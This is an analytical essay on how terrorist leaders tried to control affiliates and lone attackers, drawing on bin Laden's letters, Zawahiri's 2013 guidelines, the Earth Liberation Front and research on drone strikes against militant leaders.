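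Bin Laden kept the letter and later gave affiliates similar advice, but privately. Self-starting volunteers who knew him only from his speeches had no way to learn that he now wanted fighters in Yemen not to attack government forces.

### Were these objections moral, legal or strategic?

Zawahiri objected to killing Shia mainly because he thought it would lose the movement public support and provoke new enemies. He considered the killing justified but unwise. Atiyya's ban on killing Sunni leaders was partly a matter of timing. He told Zarqawi to smile at people even while cursing them in his heart, and said the movement could treat its opponents differently once it had power, although he thought forgiveness would still be the best course.

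The legal objections would remain even if the attacks were popular, because a group can't rely on *tatarrus* every week if it applies only in rare circumstances. Bin Laden reasoned similarly about oaths when he criticised Faisal Shahzad, who had tried to bomb Times Square in 2010, for breaking the one he swore when he became an American citizen.

Moral objections are harder to isolate, because the leaders usually gave a practical reason alongside them. Lahoud and colleagues believe bin Laden was deeply troubled by the suffering other jihadists caused Muslims. That may be true, but he also believed those deaths were ruining his movement's reputation, and an apology would have addressed both concerns.

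The leaders who complained about dead Muslims in Iraq and Pakistan were still trying to kill Americans in large numbers. The Intercept reported on further letters from the house, in which bin Laden observed that smoking killed 400,000 people a year without causing mass protests against tobacco companies. He concluded that the deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan were too few to change American policy, and that large attacks on the United States remained necessary.

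The quarrel with Zarqawi is a good example of Shapiro's induced preferences. Both sides wanted the Americans out of Iraq and regarded Shia beliefs as false. Zarqawi thought a sectarian war would drive the Americans out, whereas Zawahiri thought it would lose the public support they needed. But their underlying preferences probably differed too. Orton calls Zarqawi's hatred of the Shia pathological, and if Zarqawi wanted a sectarian war for its own sake, he wouldn't have given it up because Zawahiri wrote to him that it was bad strategy.

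### Dissociate, absorb or keep advising?

On 3 December 2010, Atiyya and another senior leader, Abu Yahya al-Libi, wrote to Hakimullah Mahsud, the head of the Pakistani Taliban, that his group's ideology, methods and behaviour broke Islamic law. They had heard that he claimed to be the one leader everybody owed allegiance to, and that he was calling anyone outside his group a rebel. This was dangerous because classical Islamic law allows a legitimate ruler to kill rebels. They warned that they would have to take "public and firm legal steps" unless they saw serious and immediate reform.

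Al-Qaeda's leaders had already condemned attacks on mosques and markets in public statements a year earlier, without naming the Pakistani Taliban. In April 2011, after the group had killed non-combatants in an attack on a hostile tribe, bin Laden asked Atiyya to keep advising them. This was much milder than the public measures his lieutenants had threatened less than five months before. Al-Qaeda's leaders may have had too little to gain from carrying out the threat, since they lived and operated in the same part of Pakistan as the group's fighters.

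The dispute over what to do about such groups produced three positions. Adam Gadahn, a Californian who was al-Qaeda's spokesman and media adviser, argued for a public break in a long letter in early 2011 (Gadahn 2011). His objection to the Iraqi branch came partly from his media work. He had been preparing an appeal to Arab Christians when the branch attacked a Catholic church in Baghdad, and he cancelled the appeal because nobody would have believed him.

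Gadahn wanted al-Qaeda to announce that the Iraqi branch had acted without orders and had declared its Islamic state without consulting al-Qaeda's leaders, and that the two leaderships had not had a working relationship for several years. The Combating Terrorism Center adds that he urged the same kind of break with the Pakistani Taliban. No senior leader had followed this advice by May 2012.

In an anonymous letter from about December 2010, by contrast, the writer saw each new branch as a sign of God's favour, complained about people who found the growing organisation a burden, and wanted al-Qaeda to announce a union with al-Shabab in Somalia. Lahoud and colleagues suspect that the writer was Zawahiri but can't confirm it, and they can't tell whether he was writing to bin Laden or about him behind his back.

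Bin Laden wanted to keep writing to all these groups and urging restraint, without granting formal membership to new ones. A public break would have given up whatever influence the leaders still had and exposed the movement's divisions. Absorbing more groups would have put al-Qaeda's name on more attacks it had not chosen. Bin Laden's compromise avoided both problems, but it relied on advice the groups could ignore, and it left the Iraqi branch inside al-Qaeda.

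### What came of each means of control?

Al-Qaeda's leaders tried all four of the shop owner's means of control, some of them several times.

| Means of control | What the leaders tried | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Bin Laden admitted Zarqawi's group in 2004 and turned al-Shabab away in 2010 | Zarqawi's group damaged al-Qaeda's reputation; Zawahiri admitted al-Shabab nine months after bin Laden died |
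| Informing | Letters to Iraq, Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan; a planned memorandum for all regional leaders | Attacks of the kind they opposed continued in Iraq and Yemen, though some letters may not have arrived |
| Watching | Requests for messengers, a report on the new leaders in Iraq and an itemised list of donations | In April 2011 bin Laden was still asking why so few letters came from Iraq |
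| Rewarding and punishing | Withholding al-Qaeda's name; a private threat to the Pakistani Taliban | No public break with any of these groups by May 2012 |

Withholding the name was probably the strongest of these, because affiliates wanted it and the leaders could refuse it at little risk. Bin Laden told al-Shabab that a formal union would give its enemies a reason to mobilise and make it harder for aid and investment to reach Somalia. He took the economic argument seriously. The Intercept found that he spent a whole paragraph of one letter on the income from palm oil trees. He also still worried that al-Shabab governed badly and punished people too harshly. Refusing a group the name can protect the leader's reputation without making the group behave better.

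### How much control did bin Laden have?

The terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross disputed Lahoud and colleagues' conclusion in *Assessing Interpretations of the New Bin Laden Documents* (2012), a Gunpowder & Lead post. He argued that the documents show bin Laden's frustration with his affiliates, which is not the same as a lack of control, since a frustrated leader may still get his way much of the time.

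Gartenstein-Ross also distinguished advice from orders. He thought bin Laden's letter to al-Shabab about fighting African Union troops read like suggestions from a man far from the battlefield. A group's decision to ignore a suggestion is weak evidence that it would have disobeyed an order.

Gartenstein-Ross wanted researchers to compare bin Laden's orders with what happened afterwards. In 2010, for example, bin Laden told al-Qaeda members to leave Waziristan, the Pakistani border region where many of them were hiding, and suggested the Afghan province of Zabul as a refuge. Around the same time, people in Zabul reported seeing more Arabs. He thought this was the right kind of evidence to look for, though he did not claim that the order had caused the move.

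He also found signs of deference in the documents. Wuhayshi had proposed that Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher, replace him as leader in Yemen. Bin Laden politely declined and asked for more evidence of Awlaki's suitability, including written accounts from Awlaki and three others of how each saw the situation in Yemen. An affiliate that cared nothing for bin Laden's authority would probably not have asked him. But the affiliate kept attacking Yemeni forces. Bin Laden may have had more say over who led the group than over whom it attacked, though one appointment is weak evidence for that.

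The evidence calls for caution for other reasons too. Soldiers took thousands of items from the house, and the researchers at West Point had no part in choosing the 17 that the government gave them. Nobody knows whether most of bin Laden's letters reached their intended recipients, so an affiliate that seems to have disobeyed him may not have heard from him. Lahoud and colleagues also warn on the Combating Terrorism Center's page for the documents that some English translations are inadequate, and they advise researchers to use the Arabic.

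Later releases have partly changed this picture. In 2015 US prosecutors used more than 150 further pages in the trial of Abid Naseer, a Pakistani man convicted of plotting an attack in Manchester. According to The Intercept, these show that bin Laden took a hands-on role in running al-Qaeda despite drone strikes and poor communications. But they also include a letter in which his chief of external operations admitted losing contact with men he had sent to carry out attacks in Britain, Russia and elsewhere in Europe. These men were al-Qaeda's own operatives on directed missions, so some of bin Laden's difficulties came from losing contact with his own people rather than from affiliates' independence.

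The CIA released hundreds of thousands more files from the house in 2017. Lahoud drew on this larger collection in *The Bin Laden Papers* and reached the same conclusion, so the small size of the 2012 sample is no longer a strong reason to reject her conclusion.

Gartenstein-Ross's distinction between advice and orders still matters, because bin Laden did not lose control of decisions he never tried to make. But al-Qaeda's leaders did sometimes try to choose the targets. Atiyya told Zarqawi to consult the leadership before widening the war, and the letter to Wuhayshi plainly warned him against attacking Yemen's army and police. There is little sign that either affiliate complied.

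## Can published rules steer people the leaders have never met?

Atiyya could at least write to Zarqawi directly. A leader who wants to advise a stranger has to publish the advice, and police, journalists and rival groups will read it too. Publishing is safer than sending a letter in one respect, because it needn't reveal where the leader or the recipient is hiding, but opponents will learn what the leader wants.

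### Bin Laden and *Inspire*

In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an online magazine in English for people who might carry out attacks on their own in the West. Bin Laden disliked at least one article, which suggested a way to turn a vehicle into a weapon. ProPublica's *New Details in the bin Laden Docs* quotes an unnamed US counterterrorism official, who said bin Laden rejected the idea as promoting indiscriminate slaughter and wrote that it did not reflect what al-Qaeda does. This account is an official's paraphrase of an enemy's letter, but it fits bin Laden's other complaints about al-Qaeda's image.

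The magazine's readers could not have known that Bin Laden objected to the article, so as far as they could tell, it was al-Qaeda's advice. He therefore had an agency problem with the people who wrote for volunteers as well as with the volunteers.

According to Lahoud and colleagues, bin Laden wanted his planned memorandum to commit regional groups to centralising all their media releases, and he asked Atiyya to assign two competent people to review everything that al-Qaeda and its branches published. He was furious when a deputy leader in Yemen issued a statement about a woman imprisoned in Saudi Arabia just as an aid flotilla was heading for Gaza, because he thought the statement competed with a much better cause. Adam Gadahn complained about online jihadist forums, which he called "repulsive to most Muslims". Reviewing official releases would have had little effect on the forums, where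 sympathisers wrote what they liked.

Al-Qaeda may already know some of *Inspire*'s readers. In The National's *Al Qaeda propaganda triggers fears of rise in lone wolf terror* (2025), Antonio Giustozzi of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says that al-Qaeda usually approaches possible attackers on social media or in person before trusting them with such material. He says the magazine is aimed at people who are already converted. Readers who come to it this way can ask somebody what it means, so they are more like recruits than self-starting volunteers.

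### Faisal Shahzad's oath

Bin Laden complained that Faisal Shahzad had broken a rule that a stranger could easily have followed. Shahzad told the court that he had lied when he swore his citizenship oath. Writing to Atiyya in October 2010, bin Laden called this a betrayal that went beyond the lies Islamic law permits in war. In Lahoud and colleagues' account of his reasoning, the rule covered naturalised citizens, who take an oath, but not visa holders or people born American. Such a rule is easier to follow than one against "excessive" violence, because people know whether they have sworn an oath but must judge for themselves what is excessive.

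The Combating Terrorism Center published two English translations of this passage, which Cameron compares in *Key bin Laden para raises translation and other questions*. In one, bin Laden supposes that Shahzad may not have known the rule. The other omits that sentence. Cameron also thinks Lahoud and colleagues paid too much attention to public relations, and that bin Laden probably wanted fighters to keep their oaths because God's law required it.

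If ignorance of the rule was the problem, publishing it would have been an obvious remedy. Bin Laden instead asked Atiyya to raise the matter with the Pakistani Taliban. He also wanted to know whether their leader, who appeared in a photograph with Shahzad, had known about the oath.

Shahzad is a mixed case because he was a stranger to bin Laden but not to the group that trained him. KNAU's *Bin Laden Papers Show Him Frustrated, Marginalized*, an NPR report, says that the Pakistani Taliban trained him and that bin Laden apparently knew nothing of the plot. A private letter to the Pakistani Taliban might have reached their next trainee, but it would not have reached a naturalised American who had only read *Inspire*.

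West Point published the letter a year after bin Laden's death. Cameron suggested that naturalised Americans who looked to bin Laden for guidance would be much less likely to attack the country if they knew his view. One of Cameron's readers replied that the US government therefore had a reason to circulate it. Bin Laden's opponents had more to gain from publicising this rule than al-Qaeda did, because it excluded some people al-Qaeda might otherwise have used.

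### Zawahiri's guidelines

Zawahiri published his *General Guidelines for Jihad* in September 2013, and Orton (2015) reproduces it in English in *Al-Qaeda Issues Strategic Guidelines for Jihadist Warfare*. Zawahiri told fighters to concentrate on America and its allies and to avoid fighting local governments unless they had to. He told them to leave Shia and other Muslim sects alone unless attacked, and not to meddle with Christians, Sikhs and Hindus in Muslim countries. He also told them not to kill non-combatants, or attack enemies in mosques, markets and gatherings where they mix with Muslims or with people who are not fighting. Fighters who made a mistake were to publicly dissociate themselves from whoever was responsible and try to compensate the victims.

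Zawahiri asked leaders, supporters and sympathisers to pass the guidelines on, even to "ordinary individuals", because they contained "no hidden secrets".

Al-Qaeda usually gave this kind of instruction in private. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Zawahiri’s Latest Message* (2013) lists the reasons: public corrections expose the movement's quarrels, reveal its strategy to opponents and can put affiliates at risk. It concludes that Zawahiri went public anyway because his private guidance either wasn't arriving or was having no effect.

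Unlike a private letter, publication also let a fighter in Syria compare his commander's orders with Zawahiri's. A commander who disagreed with Zawahiri then had to comply or let his own men see him defy al-Qaeda's leader. In effect, Zawahiri was asking the rank and file to watch their commanders for him. That can only work where a follower has a commander and comrades. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought he was mainly addressing members of affiliates in North Africa and the Middle East, not the movement as a whole.

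A lone reader in the West would have found the guidelines harder to apply. They describe attacks on Western interests anywhere in the world as the fighters' "foremost duty", but they also forbid killing non-combatants, a term they don't define. One rule generally protects anyone who has not fought the movement "or helped those who have", and a reader looking for an excuse could count every taxpayer as a helper. Other rules allow fighters to take on a local government when forced to, and require them to spare their opponents' families as far as they can. A commander can discuss such exceptions with someone who knows the local situation, while a self-starting volunteer has to interpret them alone.

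### Did the guidelines change anything?

Published rules may have influenced organised groups. In December 2013 the Yemeni branch attacked the Defence Ministry in Sanaa and killed medics and patients in the hospital there. Its military commander apologised in a video, said the branch did not fight this way, and later offered the families compensation and medical treatment. Zawahiri had asked for something close to this three months earlier. In March 2014 a smaller group, the Abdullah Azzam Brigades, said it had not meant to harm passers-by in a Beirut bombing. Jihadology's *The Guidelines* judged that Zawahiri's text had probably helped inspire both statements, but said there was no definitive proof.

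The Yemeni branch also had its own reasons to behave this way. Using data on individual attacks and jihadist publications in Arabic, *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) found that the branch limited its violence against civilians to show that it was relatively moderate. It stressed its restraint further when a more violent rival appeared. A group in that position might have apologised in 2013 whatever Zawahiri had written. Stout (2013), in *Go Home Zawahiri, You’re Drunk*, went further and thought the guidelines showed al-Qaeda trying to look like the leader of a movement that others were leading.

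In June 2013, Islamic State rejected Zawahiri's demand that it return to Iraq. He published the guidelines three months later, but the group still did not obey him, and he expelled it from al-Qaeda in February 2014.

These examples all concern organisations, which can investigate a mistake, speak for their members and pay compensation, so they are weak evidence about people who act alone.

### Correcting an attack after it has happened

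The Yemeni branch tried to steer lone attackers more directly in 2016. On 12 June, Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a gay nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Eleven days later the branch released a four-page "Inspire Guide" about the shooting. In *New AQAP Publication Encourages Additional Attacks Following Orlando*, an Anti-Defamation League article, Segal (2016) reports that the guide's stated purpose was to "put right and correct" attacks by individuals so that they served the movement's general policy.

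The guide praised the attack but complained about the choice of victims. The victims belonged to minorities, so news coverage focused on hatred of those minorities. According to a summary posted by Global & Disaster Medicine, a blog, the branch thought this had hidden Mateen's real motive, which was revenge for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The guide had no moral objection to killing such people, which it called a duty, and said only that it would be better to avoid places where minorities gather.

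A leader can use a review of this kind to tell later volunteers how the public understood an act, which they may be badly placed to judge. The review also carries little security risk, because the attack is over and the leader isn't giving away a plan.

But a review comes too late to change the attack or the first week of news coverage, and the person it criticises is usually dead or in prison. It can only affect future volunteers who read it and care what the reviewer thinks. Mateen had declared support for Islamic State, so the branch was trying to correct a supporter of a rival group. The guide addressed this by saying that no group had a monopoly on "Lone Jihad".

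The praise probably also undermined the correction, because a reader who wanted to attack a minority learned from the guide that al-Qaeda's branch would still honour him for it.

The second guide, a month later, offered almost no correction. A lorry driver had killed 86 people in a Bastille Day crowd in Nice, and the guide said he had carried out the attack "in its totality and perfection", according to ADL's *AQAP Releases Issue 2 Inspire Guide After Nice Attack*. Zawahiri had told fighters to avoid mixed gatherings like this one, and Muslims were among the dead. A volunteer who had read both documents could reasonably conclude that Zawahiri's rule did not apply in France.

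Later that year the third guide criticised Islamic State for using women in a failed attack in Paris, and the fourth praised bombings in New York and New Jersey. Global & Disaster Medicine notes that the guides also let the branch take credit for attacks. This gave the branch a reason to be lenient, because it could not easily share the credit for an attack it had condemned.

### The Earth Liberation Front

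Al-Qaeda turned to published rules after years of private letters, but for the Earth Liberation Front they were almost the only means of control from the start. Leader and Probst (2003), in *The Earth Liberation Front and Environmental Terrorism*, describe a group with no discernible structure that relied on people who understood its goals to act on their own initiative. They report that the Front and its sister organisation, the Animal Liberation Front, were believed responsible for some 600 criminal acts and about $43 million in damage between 1996 and 2002.

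The Front had three guidelines. Participants were to cause economic damage to those who profit from destroying the natural environment, to educate the public about that destruction, and to take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or otherwise. Anyone who followed them could use the Front's name without asking permission.

Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, argued that having no leaders brought the Earth Liberation Front people whom an ordinary organisation would have lost. An organisation with leaders eventually has to decide, for example, whether it opposes capitalism as such, and some members will leave whichever way it decides. The Front asked people to agree only on stopping the destruction of nature, so supporters with clashing ideologies could act under one name without settling their differences.

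The Front's volunteers had to agree on much less than the members of Louis Beam's cells, who were supposed to share a whole philosophy. But the Front's rules also left much more for each volunteer to decide, including which companies or laboratories were destroying nature and how to find out.

This mattered on 21 May 2001, when five people set fire to the main building of the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. According to the Daily Emerald, a student newspaper in Oregon, they believed a professor there was genetically engineering poplar trees. In its statement, the Front called such trees "an ecological nightmare" for native forests. About 50 staff and graduate students lost papers, books or workspace. Authorities said the fire mostly destroyed or damaged work on endangered species, wetland restoration, and urban forestry and gardening, according to the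 environmental magazine Grist.

The arsonists were partly right about the professor, Toby Bradshaw. He had some genetically engineered poplars, according to Beaver's Digest's *Cut down trees, GMOs, arson threats*, but they were in a greenhouse on the property and survived. The fire did $7 million of damage to the building. The University of Washington promised in *UW submits emergency funding request, seeks public’s help to restore work* (2001) that its research would continue, and it asked the state for $5.4 million to help it rebuild. The fire failed by the Front's own aims, because it destroyed conservation work but not the engineered trees.

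The Front also claimed responsibility for a fire the same day at a poplar nursery in Oregon. The nursery's managers told reporters they did not grow engineered trees there, though a university genetics group had once owned the land.

In Crosscut's *ELF members gained nothing by the UW arson* (2008), a former member of the center's staff remembered seeing pet snakes in boxes, stacked carefully under a tree well away from the flames. The arsonists had apparently taken the rule about animals seriously, although any large fire endangers the people who have to put it out. They could see the snakes, but to apply the rule about who deserved economic damage, they needed to know what Bradshaw was growing, where he kept it and who else used the building, and no guidelines could have told them that. Prosecutors said they belonged to a cell known as "the Family", so they had comrades to check their facts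 with and still chose badly.

The Front may also have had some control through deciding which actions to claim. It claimed the Seattle fire eleven days later, and an FBI spokeswoman quoted in HeraldNet's *ELF says it set fire to UW plant center* said such delays were usual. The FBI suspected that the Front waited to make sure nobody had been hurt. If so, whoever issued the claims could withhold the Front's name from an action that broke the rule about injuries. That would have protected the Front's reputation, but it did not affect the choice of building in Seattle.

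### When almost any target will do

Islamic State had much less need to steer its volunteers, because they could hardly choose a wrong target. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* (2019), written by a staff member of Europol's counter-terrorism centre, explains that the group had declared civilians in Western countries legitimate targets and openly encouraged indiscriminate violence against them. Its leaders, or whoever had the authority, decided afterwards which attackers to call their "soldiers" and ignored incidents that did not suit them.

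The earlier road protest example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a second leader is less particular and loses only a tenth as much when followers stray from the ideal. Both leaders have followers who want to be three steps bolder than their leader wants, and the chance of success is still 0.8 after silence and 0.6 after a message.

| Illustrative leader | Expected value of silence | Expected value of a message that followers believe |
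|---|---|---|
| Particular about what followers do | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| Content with almost anything | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The leader with narrow aims needs to send the message, while the leader with broad aims does better by saying nothing. In Shapiro's formula, β is the harm from a wrong choice. As β approaches zero, a message is worth its risk only in increasingly unusual situations. A leader with broad aims can therefore tolerate followers who would be disastrous for a leader with narrow aims.

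How broad a group's aims are depends on what it has to lose. Orton notes that in September 2007, when the Islamic State's forerunner was in difficulty in Iraq, its military leader told fighters in a speech to treat Sunni tribes more gently. Before 2015 the group's leaders also seemed reluctant to commit fully to attacks in the West. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* suggests that they may have feared for the state they were building, while some European members were pushing for attacks on their home countries. If that is right, the group had an ordinary agency problem until its leaders adopted the European members' view.

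Islamic State still had to know something about a stranger to call him its soldier, and it found this increasingly hard to check. The study calls Islamic State's claim to the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017 "flawed". After a fatal stabbing in Melbourne in November 2018, the group's news agency cited a "security source" to claim the attacker as one of its fighters. Days later, its weekly newsletter wrote that it had learned of the attack from the media.

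### Have later attackers kept to published limits?

The evidence on individual attackers is thin. The clearest case of volunteers using *Inspire* is the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Segal wrote in 2016 that theirs was the only attack fully carried out in the United States with directions from the magazine. They took their method from *Inspire* but apparently not their target. According to *Al-Qa‘ida’s Recent Calls to Conduct Attacks in the US* (2025), a bulletin from the US National Counterterrorism Center, they had considered Boston's Fourth of July festivities and the city's police stations, and settled on the marathon because their bombs were ready in time. Zawahiri published his guidelines five months later, so the bombing can't show whether volunteers obeyed them.

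In 2015 a gunman killed four US Marines at two military sites in Tennessee. His choice of military targets fit the guidelines, but the NCTC bulletin traces his inspiration to Anwar al-Awlaki's writings and videos and does not mention Zawahiri. He may have wanted to attack the military anyway. To show that a published limit had worked, researchers would need an attacker who had read it and passed over a target because of it, and neither of these cases fits.

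The bulletin also describes a Saudi trainee who killed three members of the US military at a naval air station in Florida in 2019. He had been in regular contact with the Yemeni branch and had shared his plans with it, so it had a chance to influence his choice that it never had with the Boston bombers. Britain's counter-terrorism police would probably call his attack "enabled".

Attacks since 2025 are harder to use as a test, because al-Qaeda's published limits now conflict. In June 2025 Sa'd Atif al-Aulaqi, who had taken over the Yemeni branch the year before, said in a video that there was no distinction between civilian and military targets. The branch also published two more Inspire Guides that summer, and in the first it used the recent killing of two Israeli Embassy employees in Washington to call for further attacks. Religion Watch's *Jihadist terrorism taking familiar shape, but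 academic researchers remain blindsided* (September 2026) reported recent growth in propaganda urging Muslims in the West to act alone.

Someone who attacked civilians after reading these statements would be breaking Zawahiri's 2013 rule but following al-Aulaqi's 2025 statement. An investigator could not tell from the choice of target whether either man had influenced it. In public, at least, the Yemeni branch has moved towards Islamic State's position. In 2016 it told volunteers that they could choose the wrong victims, but its leader's 2025 statement treated far fewer victims as wrong choices.

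## Do groups with weaker leaders attack civilians more?

It is hard to tell whether a leader's advice influenced a particular lone attacker. Armed groups provide better data because some carry out hundreds of attacks and their leaders differ in how much control they have. If leaders restrain their followers, groups should attack civilians more when their leaders are weak, far away or recently dead. The political scientist Max Abrahms and his co-authors have done much of the research on this.

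Abrahms, in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, gives three reasons why junior members should be more eager than their leaders to attack civilians. They may hope that atrocities will earn them promotion. They have less access to the group's resources, so they choose softer targets. They also have less experience of such conflicts, so they are worse at seeing the political risks of indiscriminate violence. His example of someone seeking promotion is "Jihadi John", who appeared in Islamic State's beheading videos, but a reader replied that he was probably acting on orders. The same objection applies to the statistics, because an attack on civilians looks the same in a database whether the leader ordered it or failed to prevent it.

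### Comparing groups with one another

*Explaining Terrorism* (Abrahms and Potter, 2015) found that, in a sample of militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, those without centralised leadership were more prone to attack civilians. It also found that groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective about their targets after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. Its case study examines how the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian armed group, came to use terrorism in the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. The paper argues that the group's junior members already had reasons to attack civilians, and that pressure on the leaders left these members free to do so.

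The comparison between Middle Eastern groups is hard to interpret because groups don't become decentralised at random. A government may break up a group's leadership because the group is already attacking civilians. The case study helps by tracing the order of events within one group. But whatever put pressure on the Brigade's leaders could also have angered its members, and the two effects are hard to separate in the history of a single group.

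Abrahms, Ward and Kennedy (2018), in *Explaining Civilian Attacks*, studied 238 terrorist groups between 1998 and 2005 and found that affiliates were more likely than their parent groups to attack civilians. Their principal-agent theory predicted this better than existing explanations did. Al-Qaeda's trouble with Zarqawi fits the finding, but joining al-Qaeda did not make him want a sectarian war, since he had set out his plan for one before bin Laden admitted his group. Violent groups may be more likely to become affiliates, in which case affiliates would attack civilians more than their parents do even if distance from the leader made no difference.

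Both studies assume that leaders want less violence against civilians than their followers do. *What Terrorist Leaders Want* (Abrahms, Mroszczyk and Beauchamp, 2016) tested this by analysing propaganda videos, and found that leaders favoured significantly less indiscriminate violence than their operatives committed. But leaders have a reason to look restrained in public. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) reports that terrorist groups claim only a small portion of their attacks, and that their leaders generally deny that their operatives were responsible. A leader who would falsely deny an attack might also pretend to disapprove of such attacks in a video. Bin Laden's private letters are better evidence because he was not writing them for the public.

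### Comparing strikes that hit with strikes that missed

Suppose a drone strike kills a group's leader, and the group attacks more often over the next six months. The killing may have caused the increase, but the United States may also have targeted him because the group was becoming more dangerous. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones helps because both sets of groups had a leader who was targeted. If only luck decided which attempts succeeded, the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened in the other groups if their leaders had lived.

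Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, used this method in the Afghan-Pakistani region and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both places, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after a successful strike. Abrahms and Mierau tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that the strikes had empowered junior members who felt less restraint towards civilians.

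Rigterink (2021), in *The wane of command*, applied the method to Pakistan with more detailed data. She points out that Abrahms and Mierau's source on drone strikes there had put several organisations under the name "Taliban", so they had to treat all the region's groups as one and leave out the years after 2011. Strikes became more likely to kill their targets over time, while the groups she studied increased their attacks more than eightfold between 2004 and 2015. An analysis that cannot separate groups or adjust for the date might therefore make it look as if the killings caused a rise that was already under way.

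Rigterink followed 13 groups month by month from 2004 to 2015. She read 443 accounts of individual strikes and found 137 that targeted a named person whom the accounts called a leader. US officials have a reason to exaggerate the importance of people they kill, so she checked the names against profiles of militant groups compiled at Stanford University. Only 45 of the 137 strikes targeted someone the Stanford researchers also considered a leader. Fifteen of these killed their target and 30 missed.

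Her estimate is the change in a group's monthly attacks after a hit minus the change after a miss. For example, if one group goes from 10 attacks a month to 16 after a hit, and another goes from 10 to 12 after a miss, the estimated effect of a leader's death is four more attacks a month. She also adjusts for lasting differences between groups and for anything that affected all of them in a given month.

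Misses seem to have been mostly luck. Some leaders had just left the building or had not yet arrived, others were only wounded, and a few turned up alive after credible reports of their deaths. Ten leaders survived one strike and died in another. Hits and misses did not differ significantly in the importance of the leader, the number of civilians killed or earlier action by Pakistan's army. But with only 45 strikes, some sizeable differences would not be statistically significant. Thirty percent of the misses but only 13% of the hits targeted someone who had at some point led a whole group, and on the lower estimates the misses killed an average of 4.6 civilians, compared with 0.9 for the hits.

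Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in the second (47.7%), third (70.3%) and sixth (52.5%) months. It averaged about 36% over all six months and had disappeared by the eighth. Misses had no detectable effect. An earlier version of Rigterink's article put the increase at 29 attacks per group, or 43%, over six months, but the published monthly figures replace this estimate.

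Rigterink considered whether groups had brought forward attacks they were already planning. If so, attacks should have dropped later, but she found no significant drop. She also considered whether journalists were more likely to report attacks after a leader's death. For this to explain a significant increase in even one month, they would have had to report every attack after a hit and only about 65% of attacks after a miss.

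### Was loss of control the cause?

The comparison shows what happens after a leader dies, but a death can do more than weaken control. A group might want revenge, for example, or lose the skills it needs for large attacks. Rigterink worked out what each explanation predicts and checked the predictions against her data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| The new leader has less control | More attacks on civilians, more unclaimed attacks, splits and infighting, with a bigger rise in centralised groups | Support for all of these, some of it weak |
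| The group has lost capacity | Many small or failed attacks in place of a few big ones | No support |
| The group is showing its resolve or taking revenge | Prompt, claimed attacks on high-profile targets | More claimed attacks and more attacks on military targets, but no increase in attacks with American victims |
| Civilian deaths in the strikes have angered people | More attacks after strikes that kill civilians | No support |

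She concludes that loss of control is the most likely explanation, with some evidence for signalling or revenge. But her result for civilian targets adds very little because her categories overlap. The groups averaged 5.07 attacks a month, and 5.06 of those were on civilian targets, so the rise in attacks on civilians is almost the same result as the rise in all attacks. Attacks on military targets also rose, by roughly 70% to 80% in the same three months. Her data therefore show more violence of most kinds, without the switch from soldiers to civilians that Abrahms and Mierau found.

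The unclaimed attacks are better evidence for loss of control. A group that wants to show its strength or avenge its leader has good reason to claim its attacks, whereas a leader may prefer to stay silent about an attack he did not want. Unclaimed attacks rose significantly in three of the six months. The evidence of splits and infighting also supports loss of control, but infighting was rare, and Rigterink measured splits only roughly, by the first recorded attack by a small affiliated group.

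Revenge or signalling probably also played some part. The total number of attacks did not rise significantly until the second month, which seems slow for either, but claimed attacks increased in the month of the strike. *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Papadogeorgou, 2025), a more recent study of air strikes in general, also supports signalling. It used declassified records from Vietnam and Afghanistan that gave the exact place and time of each strike. Insurgents retaliated about a week after being bombed, and in Afghanistan they concentrated on the areas around US bases. Harm to civilians did not explain the retaliation, which looked more like an attempt to show resolve than revenge for the dead. The study did not single out strikes on leaders, but the one-week delay suggests that signalling explains the early claimed attacks better than it explains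 a rise two to six months later.

### How much depends on al-Qaeda?

Rigterink counted attacks by al-Qaeda's branches as attacks by al-Qaeda. Her data include 907 attacks by the branch in the Arabian Peninsula, 637 by the one in Iraq and 248 by the one in North Africa, but only 30 by al-Qaeda itself. When she left out every branch except the small one in the Indian subcontinent, the increase after a leader's death was no longer significant in any month.

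Rigterink includes the branches because some of their leaders spent time in Pakistan's border region, al-Qaeda's central leaders at least tried to control them, and the United States hoped that killing those leaders would weaken them. She also reports that if the branches are counted as separate organisations, affiliates carry out more attacks after a leader's death. Either way, the main result depends heavily on what affiliates did, and the increase was concentrated outside both Pakistan and Afghanistan. She suggests that a new leader may find distant operatives especially hard to control.

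This is hard to reconcile with the letters from bin Laden's house. If he and his circle had as little control over the branches as Lahoud and colleagues concluded, killing one of them should not have changed the branches' behaviour much within a few months. Perhaps the leaders had more influence than the letters suggest, as Gartenstein-Ross thought. Or perhaps the branches increased their attacks for local reasons that happened to coincide with the strikes. Rigterink ran further regressions to look for such regional trends, but a coincidence is hard to rule out with so few successful strikes.

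The same problem affects her test of whether a leader's death matters more in centralised groups. She classed only al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban as having strong central control. She found a bigger effect in those two, and no significant rise in attacks in any month in the other groups. But six of the 15 successful strikes killed al-Qaeda leaders and only one killed a Taliban leader, so the comparison is mostly between al-Qaeda and the other groups, which differ from it in many ways besides structure.

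### Do leaders really hold their followers back?

Leaders do not always restrain their members. Abrahms makes an exception for Islamic State, whose leaders favoured mass-casualty attacks on civilians around the world. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), he said that killing them therefore carried little strategic risk. He contrasted them with the leaders of al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, who he said held their members back. Al-Qaeda's leaders did so only selectively, since bin Laden wanted the group to kill fewer Muslims but more Americans.

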